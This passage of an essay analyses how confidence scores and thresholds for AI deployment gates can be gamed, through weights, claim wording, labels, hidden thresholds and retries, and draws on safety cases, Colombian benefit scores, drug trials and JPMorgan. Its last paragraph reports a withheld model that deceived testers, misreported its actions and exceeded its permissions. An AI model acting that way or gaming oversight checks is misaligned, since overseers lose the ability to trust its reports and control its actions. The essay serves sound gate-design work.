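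The same arithmetic penalises engineers for being candid. If an engineer notices an eighth thing that could go wrong and adds it to the argument, again at 0.98, the score falls from 0.868 to 0.851. Barrett and colleagues point out that more thorough cases will therefore tend to score lower. To compensate, Assurance 2.0 lets assessors multiply a result by a manual factor or override it. A factor of 1.04 raises 0.868 to 0.903, so whoever sets the factor can decide whether the system is released. Barrett and colleagues call these adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and suggest limiting them or requiring a written justification.

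An operator can also raise the score by weakening a claim without changing the structure. Evidence that supports "monitoring detects every novel attack within one day" at 0.80 might support "within three days" at 0.95. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar choice between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker one with more. Choosing the weaker claim is fine if the board reads it. But a board that sees only 0.95 cannot tell that the claim changed, so a gate needs fixed wording as well as a fixed structure.

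### A new formula and a new choice

Bloomfield and Rushby, who originated Assurance 2.0, write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that they "no longer recommend" the product and the sum of doubts for general use. In a large argument, both methods produce very low figures for the top claim, and these hardly reflect how the argument works. In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several supporting claims.

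In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports the claim with a confidence of 0.95, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with a confidence of 0.90. Because the two techniques work differently, Bloomfield and Rushby treat them as diverse checks and multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 0.995.

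Other cases need other formulas. If the supporting claims deal with separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take an average weighted by how much of the risk each hazard carries. If one piece of evidence covers only concerns that another already covers, they use the higher figure. The older rules remain right for some steps. An assessor who has two claims at 0.95 and 0.90 can therefore arrive at very different totals:

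| How the assessor classifies the two claims | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| Both must hold, and they are independent | 0.855 |
| They cover separate hazards of equal weight | 0.925 |
| One covers everything the other does | 0.95 |
| They are diverse checks on the same claim | 0.995 |

This method is better, since each formula is right for some arguments and the old ones were wrong for many, but it replaces one way of gaming the score with another. With a threshold of 0.90, the choice of label alone can decide whether a system passes, and "diverse" gives the highest score. That label is also easy to claim wrongly. If a team misreads the specification and then writes both the tests and the analysis, both will contain the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two claims, each with a confidence of 0.49. Multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 0.74, but the true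 figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98, depending on how much the evidence overlaps.

The safeguard is to multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the label is right. In the software example, 90% confidence that the checks are diverse and independent lowers the total from 0.995 to just under 0.90. This discourages careless labelling, but it also lets the operator raise its score by removing the static analysis from the file, because testing alone gave 0.95. Even if the two checks overlapped completely, the tests would still support the claim at 0.95, so a sensible total lies between 0.95 and 0.995.

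### Weighted sums and minimum rules

Suppose the hospital scores its X-ray system on four components: 0.90 for accuracy on standard images, 0.95 for security, 0.60 for blurred images and 0.90 for documentation. With equal weights the total is 0.8375. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 it is 0.885. Changing the weights can produce any total from 0.60 to 0.95. Giving blurred images a weight of 0.05 and dividing the rest equally among the other three components is enough to clear a threshold of 0.90.

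A weight should reflect how much harm a weakness could cause, and a rare kind of image can account for most of the missed tumours. The person who proposes counting blurred images for 5% of the score may be making an honest mistake, because such images might make up only 5% of the hospital's scans.

Even if the hospital fixes equal weights in advance, the operator can still change the list of components. It might report security as three components, for access control, encryption and logging, each at 0.95. With six components, the weight of blurred images falls from a quarter to a sixth, and the total rises from 0.8375 to 0.875. The operator therefore gains by splitting its strong components when the score is an average. If the score is a product, it gains by merging components.

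A minimum rule removes both of these options. The hospital's system scores 0.60 whatever the weights are and however many security components the operator lists. The operator can still hide the weak result by averaging it with a stronger one. If the operator combines standard and blurred images into a single component called image accuracy, that component scores 0.75, and so does the system.

The minimum rule also discards information. A system that scores 0.60 on all four components gets the same result as this one, and a team that improves anything except its weakest component gets no credit. Measurement error makes the rule harsher still. If a system is good enough on five dimensions, but each measurement has an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold by error, the system has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Operators will ask to repeat the failed measurement, and if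 the authority lets them repeat it until it passes, selection will bias the accepted score upward.

Saparning's claim that the AI Deployment Authorisation Score resists gaming relies on a minimum rule. But each of the five dimension scores combines many tests. Control, for example, covers human override, shutdown, sandboxing and other kinds of intervention. If an assessor averages the results, a working shutdown switch can offset an override that doesn't work, and applying the minimum rule to the dimension scores won't reveal the failure.

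Saparning's other main defence is to tie every score to documents that nobody can alter unnoticed. Software computes a cryptographic hash of each document, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. Saparning argues that a mismatched hash would expose a fake audit, but this works only if somebody changed the audit after submission. An audit that was false from the beginning has a valid hash. Saparning also expects a check for required types of evidence to prevent selective disclosure. An operator that ran a bias test ten times and submitted only the best result would still pass that check, because the file contains a bias test.

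As defined, the Risk dimension gives more dangerous systems higher scores, which conflicts with an approval rule that favors high scores. Other passages suggest that a high Risk score is meant to be good. They match Risk to the legal requirements for risk management and accuracy, and say that a system should be suspended if its Risk score falls below the threshold. The approval rule works under this reading, but the dimension no longer measures the same thing, so a dangerous system with excellent risk-management documentation could outscore a harmless system with sparse documentation.

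Several dimensions and bound evidence block some methods of gaming the score but leave others open, so the claim that they prevent gaming is too strong. A more useful protection is Saparning's requirement that the authority encode each decision rule and record its versions, because outsiders can then see whether anyone changed the formula after the results came in.

### Hard conditions before the total

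A designer can also set separate requirements and calculate a total only for systems that meet them. The hospital might require at least 0.80 on blurred images. Its system, at 0.60, would then fail whatever the weights. Among systems that pass, improving any component still raises the total, whereas under a minimum rule only improving the lowest component can raise the score.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, take this approach with a format for recording how an AI agent reached a conclusion. The format measures properties such as how well the evidence supports a claim and whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Some of these measures serve as hard gates, outside the total. Chang and Chang treat the total as a reporting device and require it to be reported with the separate scores and the list of failed gates. They state that the scores measure compliance with a declared policy,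 not the quality of the reasoning. They have proposed the format but left its full evaluation for later, so nobody yet knows whether users would read the list or only the total.

Hard conditions can apply to evidence as well as to performance. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as releasing a new version of a program. If the policy requires an approved change record, the agent must supply it, and ten weaker documents cannot replace it. The software also gives every document a trust score, but uses it only to decide whether the document is acceptable as evidence, never to authorise the action. When required evidence is missing, the case goes to a human reviewer.

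In 60,000 synthetic test cases, the software never allowed an action it should have stopped. The drawback appeared in a separate set of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged these cases independently and agreed on every one. The rule-based systems were more conservative than these judges, and a general language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to their decisions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues present this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. At a deployment gate, the equivalent drawback would be that good systems wait for reviewers who eventually approve them.

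Hard conditions can also be gamed. A requirement of 0.80 on blurred images gives the operator a reason to reach 0.80 and stop. A requirement for a document ensures only that a document exists. The trust score in VeriWeave Govern depends partly on whether the text contains language that refers to the policy, which any template can supply. Each condition also needs its own threshold, which somebody has to choose and defend.

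For a system that could cause serious harm, the best of these designs seems to be the one that applies hard conditions first and then computes a total. The conditions should cover only failures that good results elsewhere can't offset. If a designer adds a condition for every conceivable weakness, good systems will fail by bad luck about as often as under a minimum rule.

### What happened when NASA researchers tested the methods

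A formula can resist obvious tricks and still produce a meaningless number. The most thorough test of this possibility, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), examines twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Six use theories that distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, and one takes a weighted average.

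Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the example published by a technique's inventors, then altered it and checked whether the answer was still plausible. They kept the inventors' weights and rules where possible, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

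In six techniques, strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and one technique rated the support for the safety claim at 0.801 when the evidence for every hazard was good. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that pointed strongly against safety, the rating fell only to 0.765, and the argument remained acceptable.

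They next treated nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. The score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system's behavior and the evidence about it had not changed. An operator could therefore raise its score from 0.079 to 0.765 by describing one hazard as nineteen. This is the same trick as splitting strong components, but its effect is much larger here than in the hospital example. Three of the techniques had this problem.

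Other failures were specific to one technique. In one, confidence in a list of hazards depends on whether an independent person checked it, whether the participants attended the workshops, and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers, well known to be incompetent, who work independently and attend every workshop. Their hazard list could earn very high confidence, because evidence of incompetence still counts as information about competence. Another technique measures the frequency of failures separately from their severity. It gave identical results for two systems whose expected harm differed by a factor of at least 100,000, because it didn't record which failures were the severe ones.

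The counterexample that should most worry a gate's designer concerns a technique that includes a figure for confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway changed that figure from 99.9% to 0.1%, from near certainty that the list is complete to near certainty that it is not, confidence that the system is safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the techniques worked, and found two studies. In one, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers varied when they judged the same argument twice. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but the researchers had apparently used the same data to tune the technique and to test it. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation agreed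 that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Their agreement measures how convincing the presentation was more than how well the technique works.

These cases may be unusual, and a technique may still be accurate enough on ordinary ones. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible, but point out that only studies of typical assessors working on typical arguments could show it. At a gate, operators also have a reason to look for the cases in which a formula fails, so those cases will not stay unusual.

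Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method isn't susceptible to these counterexamples. Their rule for separate hazards does deal with splitting, provided that the weights follow the risk, because nineteen parts of a hazard share the weight of the original. The rule does not prevent masking by itself. If 21 hazards have equal weight, twenty at 0.80 and one at 0.05 average 0.76. An earlier step protects the method by acting, in effect, as a hard condition. Before anybody calculates a total, assessors must show that the argument is logically sound and resolve every known objection to it, so evidence against safety should stop the case at that point. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this logical examination as the main test and the number as an additional tool. A gate that kept their formula but skipped the examination would lose most of the benefit.

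Graydon and Holloway asked for more than avoiding known counterexamples. They wanted evidence that different assessors reach similar figures, that different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The first is the easiest to provide, and Barrett and colleagues have started on it. They had language models play experts estimating the probability of various doubts, and averaged ten runs. But consistency proves little because, as Graydon and Holloway observe, a technique that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

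### Calibration when failures are rare

The third kind of evidence is a form of calibration, and it is the hardest to get. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of a sunny day are wrong one time in twenty, people can be 95% confident in the next such prediction. But the forecaster learns each result the next day and soon has hundreds to count.

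Suppose a developer has released 40 systems, each with a confidence score of 0.99, and none has caused a serious accident. If the score is accurate, the chance of this record is about 67%. If the true figure is 0.95, so that systems fail five times as often as the score indicates, the chance is still about 13%. The developer would need about 300 consecutive releases without a failure to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that no more than one in a hundred fail. Few developers will release 300 comparable systems, and by the three-hundredth, both the technology and the operators' knowledge of how to score well would have changed.

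Pooling records from many companies would help, but Graydon and Holloway note that accidents are rare and safety arguments are generally confidential. For now, a score of 0.99 for a high-risk system is a judgement that experience can hardly confirm or refute. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their figures are subjective judgements. Such judgements are an acceptable basis for a decision, but the decimal places suggest more precision than they have.

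Calibration is easier for the smaller claims. A developer that claims to detect novel attacks within one day can stage 50 of them and count how many its monitoring catches in time. If staff were 90% confident and the monitoring catches only 30, they learn that it misses many attacks and that they may have been overconfident. A designer should therefore prefer components that can be proved wrong quickly. These tests don't show whether the components cover everything that matters.

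### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had escaped and most probably ignited on a hot air duct.

The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed only the year before. BAE Systems had prepared it between 2002 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger posed by the duct and the refuelling equipment, but this one missed it. He blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years, which turned the safety case into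 a paperwork exercise. He also found that BAE Systems had presented its part of the work as complete although many hazards on its list were still unresolved.

The failure in the Nimrod case came before any question of how to combine figures, but it exposes a limit of every formula described so far. If the assessors do not recognise a danger, the formula has no component or weight for it and no doubt to subtract. A review office could have given high marks to each claim in the Nimrod file and multiplied them correctly, and the score would not have reflected the danger from the duct. A figure for the completeness of the hazard list helps only if a low value can block approval. In the technique that Graydon and Holloway tested, this figure moved the result by four percentage points.

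The thirty years of flying also show how a genuine record can mislead. The record was evidence that disasters were infrequent, but it could not rule out a fault that would cause a fire only under an unlucky combination of events. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to ask how much the record proved. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none.

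### Using the estimates without trusting the total

Despite their trouble with the figures, Barrett and colleagues still recommend estimating confidence, because producing an estimate improves the safety case. Anyone who has to put a number on a claim must look for ways it could be false. For instance, a successful emergency drill supports the claim that the developer can switch the system off within a day. But evidence that the developer might ignore its own protocol in a real emergency undermines that support, and the developer can respond by changing the protocol or the claim.

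The figures also help a team decide what to do first. In the cyber example, the weakest piece of evidence had a figure of 0.6 and the strongest 0.9. Under the product method, raising the weakest to 0.9 increases the total by half, while raising the strongest to 1 increases it by only a ninth. These proportions don't depend on the other five figures, so the team can use them to set priorities even if it does not trust the total. Barrett and colleagues suggest weighing this effect against how likely a doubt is to be justified and how much effort it would take to settle.

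Numbers can also expose disagreement that words conceal. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. An estimate is useful when it prompts people to debate the evidence. But Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, and those estimates helped to end the debate.

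The case for estimating confidence is plausible, but it rests on one worked argument, not a comparison of teams that did and didn't make estimates. It also assumes that people record their doubts honestly. If the total decides the release, each new doubt lowers the chance of release, as the eighth component did. A designer could require the team's list of doubts in the audit file but leave the team's own figures out of the score. The board would then see the doubts, and the team could record more of them without lowering its score.

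## Setting the threshold and keeping it fixed

A board needs a threshold before it can use a score to decide which systems to release, and it can make two kinds of mistake with that threshold. It can allow an unsafe system onto the wards (a false pass), or keep a safe one off them (a false refusal), so that patients go without a better reading of their X-rays. The right threshold depends on how the harm from a false pass compares with the harm from a false refusal.

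Let F be the cost of a false pass, R the cost of a false refusal, and p the probability that the system is safe, given the evidence. Releasing the system costs (1 − p)F on average and refusing it costs pR, so release is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + R)

If a false pass does £9 million of harm and a false refusal £1 million, p must exceed 0.90. If a false pass does 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, p must exceed 0.99. A board that chose 0.90 because it is a round number has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that one false pass is as bad as nine false refusals.

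The formula gives a threshold for a probability, but a governance confidence score is not a probability, so the board has to find out which score corresponds to a p of 0.90. If nine in ten past systems that scored about 0.87 proved safe, the threshold for the score should be 0.87. Gaming breaks this correspondence because systems that score 0.87 are then safe less often, even though the costs in the formula stay the same.

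The operator bears much of the cost of a refusal and can document it in pounds, while patients bear most of the cost of a false pass. An operator that supplies both estimates can therefore lower the threshold before it submits any evidence. A refusal often only delays the release until the team has better evidence, in which case R is the cost of the delay, not the full value of the system. Srivastava and Sah set the threshold for each decision rather than each system, so the same X-ray reader can have a low threshold for a supervised trial and a high one for unsupervised use.

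### What gaming does to a pass

Suppose operators submit 1,000 systems, of which 700 are safe. The gate passes 90% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, so 630 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes therefore has a 95.5% chance (630/660) of being safe.

Now suppose that operators learn to game the score, and half of the unsafe systems pass. The gate still approves 630 safe systems, but it also approves 150 unsafe ones, so an approved system has only an 80.8% chance (630/780) of being safe. Almost one approved system in five is now unsafe, compared with one in 22 before. The board sees only that approvals rose from 660 to 780, which it could easily mistake for progress.

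At the costs above, the gate now does more harm than refusing all 1,000 systems, which would cost £700 million. Before the gaming, its 30 false passes and 70 false refusals cost £340 million. Afterwards, false passes rose to 150 while false refusals stayed at 70, bringing the cost to £1.42 billion. The formula gives the same answer, since 80.8% is below the required 90%.

The board could respond by raising the threshold. If a stricter gate again stopped 90% of the unsafe systems but passed only 60% of the safe ones, a system that passed would have a 93.3% chance of being safe, and the mistakes would cost £550 million. That is better than refusing every system, but all 210 of the extra refusals would be of safe systems.

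### Effort gathers just below the cutoff

A sharp cutoff gives teams just below it the strongest reason to game the score. Suppose promotion is worth £1 million and each 0.01 of cosmetic improvement costs £200,000. With a threshold of 0.90, a team at 0.86 can spend £800,000 to gain £1 million. A team at 0.80 would have to spend £2 million, so it doesn't try, and a team at 0.93 has already passed. Teams between 0.85 and 0.90 therefore move up to 0.90, leaving that range empty.

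If the board raises the threshold to 0.95, scores will still cluster just above the threshold. If every team games its score, those with honest scores of 0.90 or more now reach 0.95, so the board approves roughly the systems it originally wanted. But a team that has an honest score of 0.92 and refuses to game will fail. The higher threshold therefore penalizes teams that don't game, and they will probably learn to.

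The best-documented case of scores bunching at a cutoff comes from Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide eligibility for social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied records covering about 18 million people in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. The score ran from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families needed 47 or less to qualify for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but municipalities chose when to interview people and processed the answers themselves.

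Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials. Camacho and Conover found no reliable jump in the number of families at the cutoff of 47 before 1998. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so people had usually changed the answers rather than the final score.

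Camacho and Conover also looked for innocent explanations. They applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, and found no jump at 47. They also calculated the scores for all 16 billion or so possible combinations of answers and again found no jump. Municipalities moving on to poorer neighbourhoods did not explain it either. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. This pattern fits politicians trading eligibility for votes.

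Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, in a country of about 40 million. They also identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same town and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff of 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded some 45,000 interviews in one day, all with a score of 31. Inspectors who examined only scores close to the cutoff would have missed these interviews.

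The study does not prove that publishing the formula caused the manipulation. At about the same time, people were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview. Some mayors had already used the system strategically before then, by arranging extra interviews ahead of elections. Some of the families with altered scores may also have been truly in need. But the timing suggests that a known formula is dangerous when the people who know it also enter the data.

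### Secret and random cutoffs

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but individuals still manipulated the system, according to a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that Camacho and Conover cite. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that people infer a secret rule from its decisions, and the same objection applies to a secret threshold. An operator that can adjust its score and resubmit needs only five verdicts to locate a cutoff between 0.80 and 0.96 to within 0.005.

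Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Camacho and Conover could recompute the scores because they knew Colombia's old formula. About 11% of people had a demographic component that didn't match their answers, mostly in the part that depends on income. One possible reason is that municipalities had typed the wrong minimum wage into the software. Neither a refused family nor its lawyer could find such an error if the formula were secret. A board can also move a secret threshold after seeing who has applied, without anyone outside knowing.

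A designer can avoid that last problem by giving the threshold to an outsider before submissions open and publishing it after the verdicts. The operators then don't know what score they need, but they can check afterwards that the board kept to the threshold. Each threshold works only once, so the board would have to choose a new one for the next round and explain why it differs.

Another possibility is to draw the threshold at random, which discourages gaming when it is expensive but encourages more of it when it is cheap. If the threshold can fall anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95 with equal probability, each extra 0.01 within that range raises the chance of passing by ten percentage points. If promotion is worth £1 million, each 0.01 is therefore worth £100,000. The team at 0.86 would have to pay £200,000 for each 0.01, so gaming no longer makes sense. But if cosmetic improvements cost only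 £50,000 per 0.01, every team in the range has a reason to keep gaming until it reaches 0.95, including those that would have stopped at a fixed threshold of 0.90.

It is also hard to defend to the people affected. Two hospitals could submit identical systems with identical evidence, both scoring 0.90, and one would be refused by lot. The refused operator will ask to try again, which gives it another draw unless the authority fixes one draw for each system. For most gates, it seems better to publish the formula and the threshold and keep only the test questions secret. An operator can then check the arithmetic without seeing the questions in advance.

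### How many attempts

Resubmitting an unchanged system can do as much damage as deliberate gaming. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nearly every safe system will also pass within ten attempts. In the example with 1,000 submissions, about 700 safe systems and 195 unsafe ones would pass, so a system that passed would have a 78% chance of being safe. This is lower than the 80.8% that resulted from gaming.

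Allowing even one retry would let through 63 more safe systems and 27 more unsafe ones. At £1 million for each false refusal and £9 million for each false pass, the board would save £63 million and lose £243 million, a net loss of £180 million.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the team changes nothing between them. If an audit reliably exposes a particular fault, repeating the audit won't help the operator. If the team repairs the fault, the board is judging a different system, and refusing to review it would discourage the repairs the gate is meant to prompt. A designer can distinguish these cases by requiring every resubmission to state what changed and by testing the resubmitted system on new data. The board should count attempts by product and team, because an operator could otherwise reset the count by renaming the system.

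The board can also make each attempt harder to pass. To keep an unsafe system's total chance of passing at 10% over ten attempts, the board has to limit its chance on each attempt to about 1%. Or the board can pool the results of all attempts on an unchanged system, so that a second test adds to the evidence from the first instead of replacing it.

Statisticians call this problem data peeking. A researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. *New frontiers in the p-hacking practices* reports that, in simulations, false positives increase more when researchers check more often and add fewer observations between checks. A researcher who tests after every new observation and never has to stop is certain to get a significant result eventually. An operator that can extend its trial by a week whenever the score is too low is in a similar position, so the hospital should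 fix the length of the trial as well as the threshold.

### When a rising pass rate is innocent

Drugs go through trials in stages, much as AI systems would under a deployment gate. A phase II trial tests a drug on a small group of patients, and a larger phase III trial provides the main evidence for approval. In both, researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the drug had no effect. Hundreds of millions of dollars can depend on whether a company's result falls below 5%.

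*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. It found no spike of barely significant results, although earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals. But the proportion of significant results in industry trials rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. In trials run by universities and government agencies, it hardly changed, from 34.7% to 34.8%.

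Companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, which could explain some of the rise that looks like manipulation. To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of the phase II trials and looked for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a drug's chance of continuing to phase III depended on its phase II result, then calculated how many phase III results would have been significant if companies had only dropped the weaker drugs.

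| Sponsor | Rise in significant results | Explained by dropping weaker drugs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

For the largest companies, selection accounts for about 85% of the rise, and the remainder is not statistically significant. For smaller companies, it accounts for only 29%. Their phase III results also show a sudden increase at the 5% line that continues beyond it. Adda and colleagues think this suggests that some smaller companies withheld unfavourable results. Across all companies, selection explains slightly more than half of the rise.

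The unexplained part is not a measure of fraud, because the calculation assumes that a drug does about as well in phase III as similar drugs did in phase II. Phase III trials are larger, which makes a real effect easier to detect, while drugs chosen for good early results tend to do a little worse the second time. These influences work in opposite directions, and neither is misconduct. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose, but leave that explanation for others to test.

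A board that sees more systems pass at each stage should therefore ask what happened to the systems that disappeared. A staged gate is partly meant to remove weak systems early, and the board can distinguish this from hidden failures only if operators must register every system before testing it and report the ones they abandon. Adda and colleagues could make their calculation because the registry included many trials that did not lead to further trials.

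### A worked set of conditions

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, give an unusually complete example of a threshold with its supporting conditions. Both work for Reddit, a discussion site whose communities write many of their own rules. In their design, one AI model decides whether to remove or keep a post, and a second model checks whether the written rules support that decision. Their Governance Gate would let the first model act without human review in a community only if:

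- the rules support at least 90% of its decisions there, a share they call the Defensibility Index;
- the rules could also support the opposite decision in no more than 15% of cases, which they call the Ambiguity Index;
- the audit covers at least 25 decisions.

Communities that fail stay with human reviewers. This lowers the cost of a false refusal, and so justifies a stricter gate than if failure meant no moderation. O'Herlihy and Català compared four settings on 109,186 past decisions in 270 communities:

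| Setting | Supported decisions, at least | Ambiguous decisions, at most | Communities that pass | Unsupported decisions in those communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 84.7% | 3.08% |
| Moderate | 85% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| Standard | 90% | 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 62.7% | 2.36% |

O'Herlihy and Català chose the standard setting because stricter ones reduce coverage too much for the errors they prevent. The rate of unsupported decisions was 5.66% without the gate, and the standard setting cuts it by about half. They report a 64.9% reduction, which does not follow from the rates they give.

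The moderate and standard settings admit the same share of communities. Raising the first condition from 85% to 90% therefore made no difference on this data, and the limit on ambiguity alone determined which communities were admitted. A designer who publishes a demanding threshold should make the same comparison to check whether anything is ever rejected because of it.

Setting the threshold where coverage begins to fall quickly has two weaknesses. That point depends on the shape of a curve and not on how much harm a mistake does, so the method would give the same threshold whether the mistakes were deleted jokes or missed tumours. O'Herlihy and Català also used the same decisions to choose the threshold and to report its benefits. A board that does this will tend to overstate how well its threshold works, and should test it on later cases before relying on it.

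Twenty-five decisions is also a small sample. To reach 90%, a community needs 23 supported decisions out of 25. If the true support rate is 80%, the model has about a 10% chance of reaching 90% by luck. With 250 decisions, that chance is less than one in ten thousand.

Saparning requires the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the threshold, which deals with this more directly than a minimum sample does. For 23 out of 25, the usual one-sided 95% bound, the lowest true rate still reasonably compatible with the results, is about 77%. Even 25 out of 25 gives a bound of only 89%, so a gate requiring 90% would need at least 29 decisions with no failures. A system that succeeds 92% of the time would have a bound of about 86% after 100 decisions and just over 90% after 1,000.

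Under this rule, an operator with little evidence has to gather more, whereas a minimum of 25 encourages it to stop at 25 if its score happens to be above the threshold. However, the bound accounts only for sampling error. Testing on ten thousand more standard X-rays would narrow the interval, but the board would learn nothing about how the system performs on blurred ones.

One of O'Herlihy and Català's experiments shows how easily a verdict can change while the system stays the same. They audited the same 37,286 decisions from one large community, r/AskReddit, against three versions of its rules. With only the headings, the rules could support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases, so the community would fail the gate. The figure fell to 8.8% with short descriptions added and to 7.4% with the full text, so the community would pass in both cases.

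The fuller text is a better basis for judging the decisions, so a community that writes clearer rules is not gaming the score. But the gate's owner has to specify which version of the text the audit uses, or an operator will choose the one that passes. The owner also has to fix the boundaries of each group of decisions, since merging groups can hide a failing community just as it can hide a weak component. Nobody has had a reason to exploit either choice yet, because O'Herlihy and Català worked entirely with past decisions and Reddit had not put the gate into use at the time of writing.

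### When the rule changes instead of the system

The conditions so far assume that the rule stays fixed while operators try to satisfy it, but an organisation that runs its own gate can also change the rule. In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London held a large and growing position in credit derivatives. The bank measured its risk by value at risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on all but the worst 5% of days. The position pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row.

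Senior managers approved a higher limit until the end of the month, while the office waited for a new model. The bank began using the model on 30 January. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the model cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced the position. They went on to increase it, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

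The bank had a good reason for the change, since staff believed the old model overstated risk. But JPMorgan's own task force later found that the new model relied on people copying data into spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012.

JPMorgan could have seen a problem without knowing about the spreadsheet error. If a new model halves the measured risk of an unchanged position, the old limit permits twice as much risk as before. The bank should have halved the limit as well, or explained why it now wanted to allow a larger position. By changing the measure and keeping the limit, it loosened the rule without anyone having to argue for the change.

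Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its change publicly. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued mainly that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe by letting less careful ones move ahead. The new policy replaces the commitment with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

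Anthropic claimed that a refusal costs more than it once thought, because rivals would carry on. It did not claim that its models had become safer or that a false pass had become less harmful. In the cost formula, if R rises from £1 million to £3 million while F stays at £9 million, the required probability of safety falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The reasoning is coherent and would justify a lower threshold if the estimate of R were right.

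But the company estimating the drawbacks of stopping is also the one that wants to continue. A rival is nearly always close behind, so a developer could give this reason at almost any time, and every developer that gives it makes it more convincing for the others. The commitment to pause was valuable mainly because it would bind Anthropic even when pausing had serious drawbacks. Publishing the change and its reasons at least lets outsiders see that the company now accepts a higher risk, which JPMorgan's shareholders could not see about their bank in February 2012.

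Seven months later, in late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

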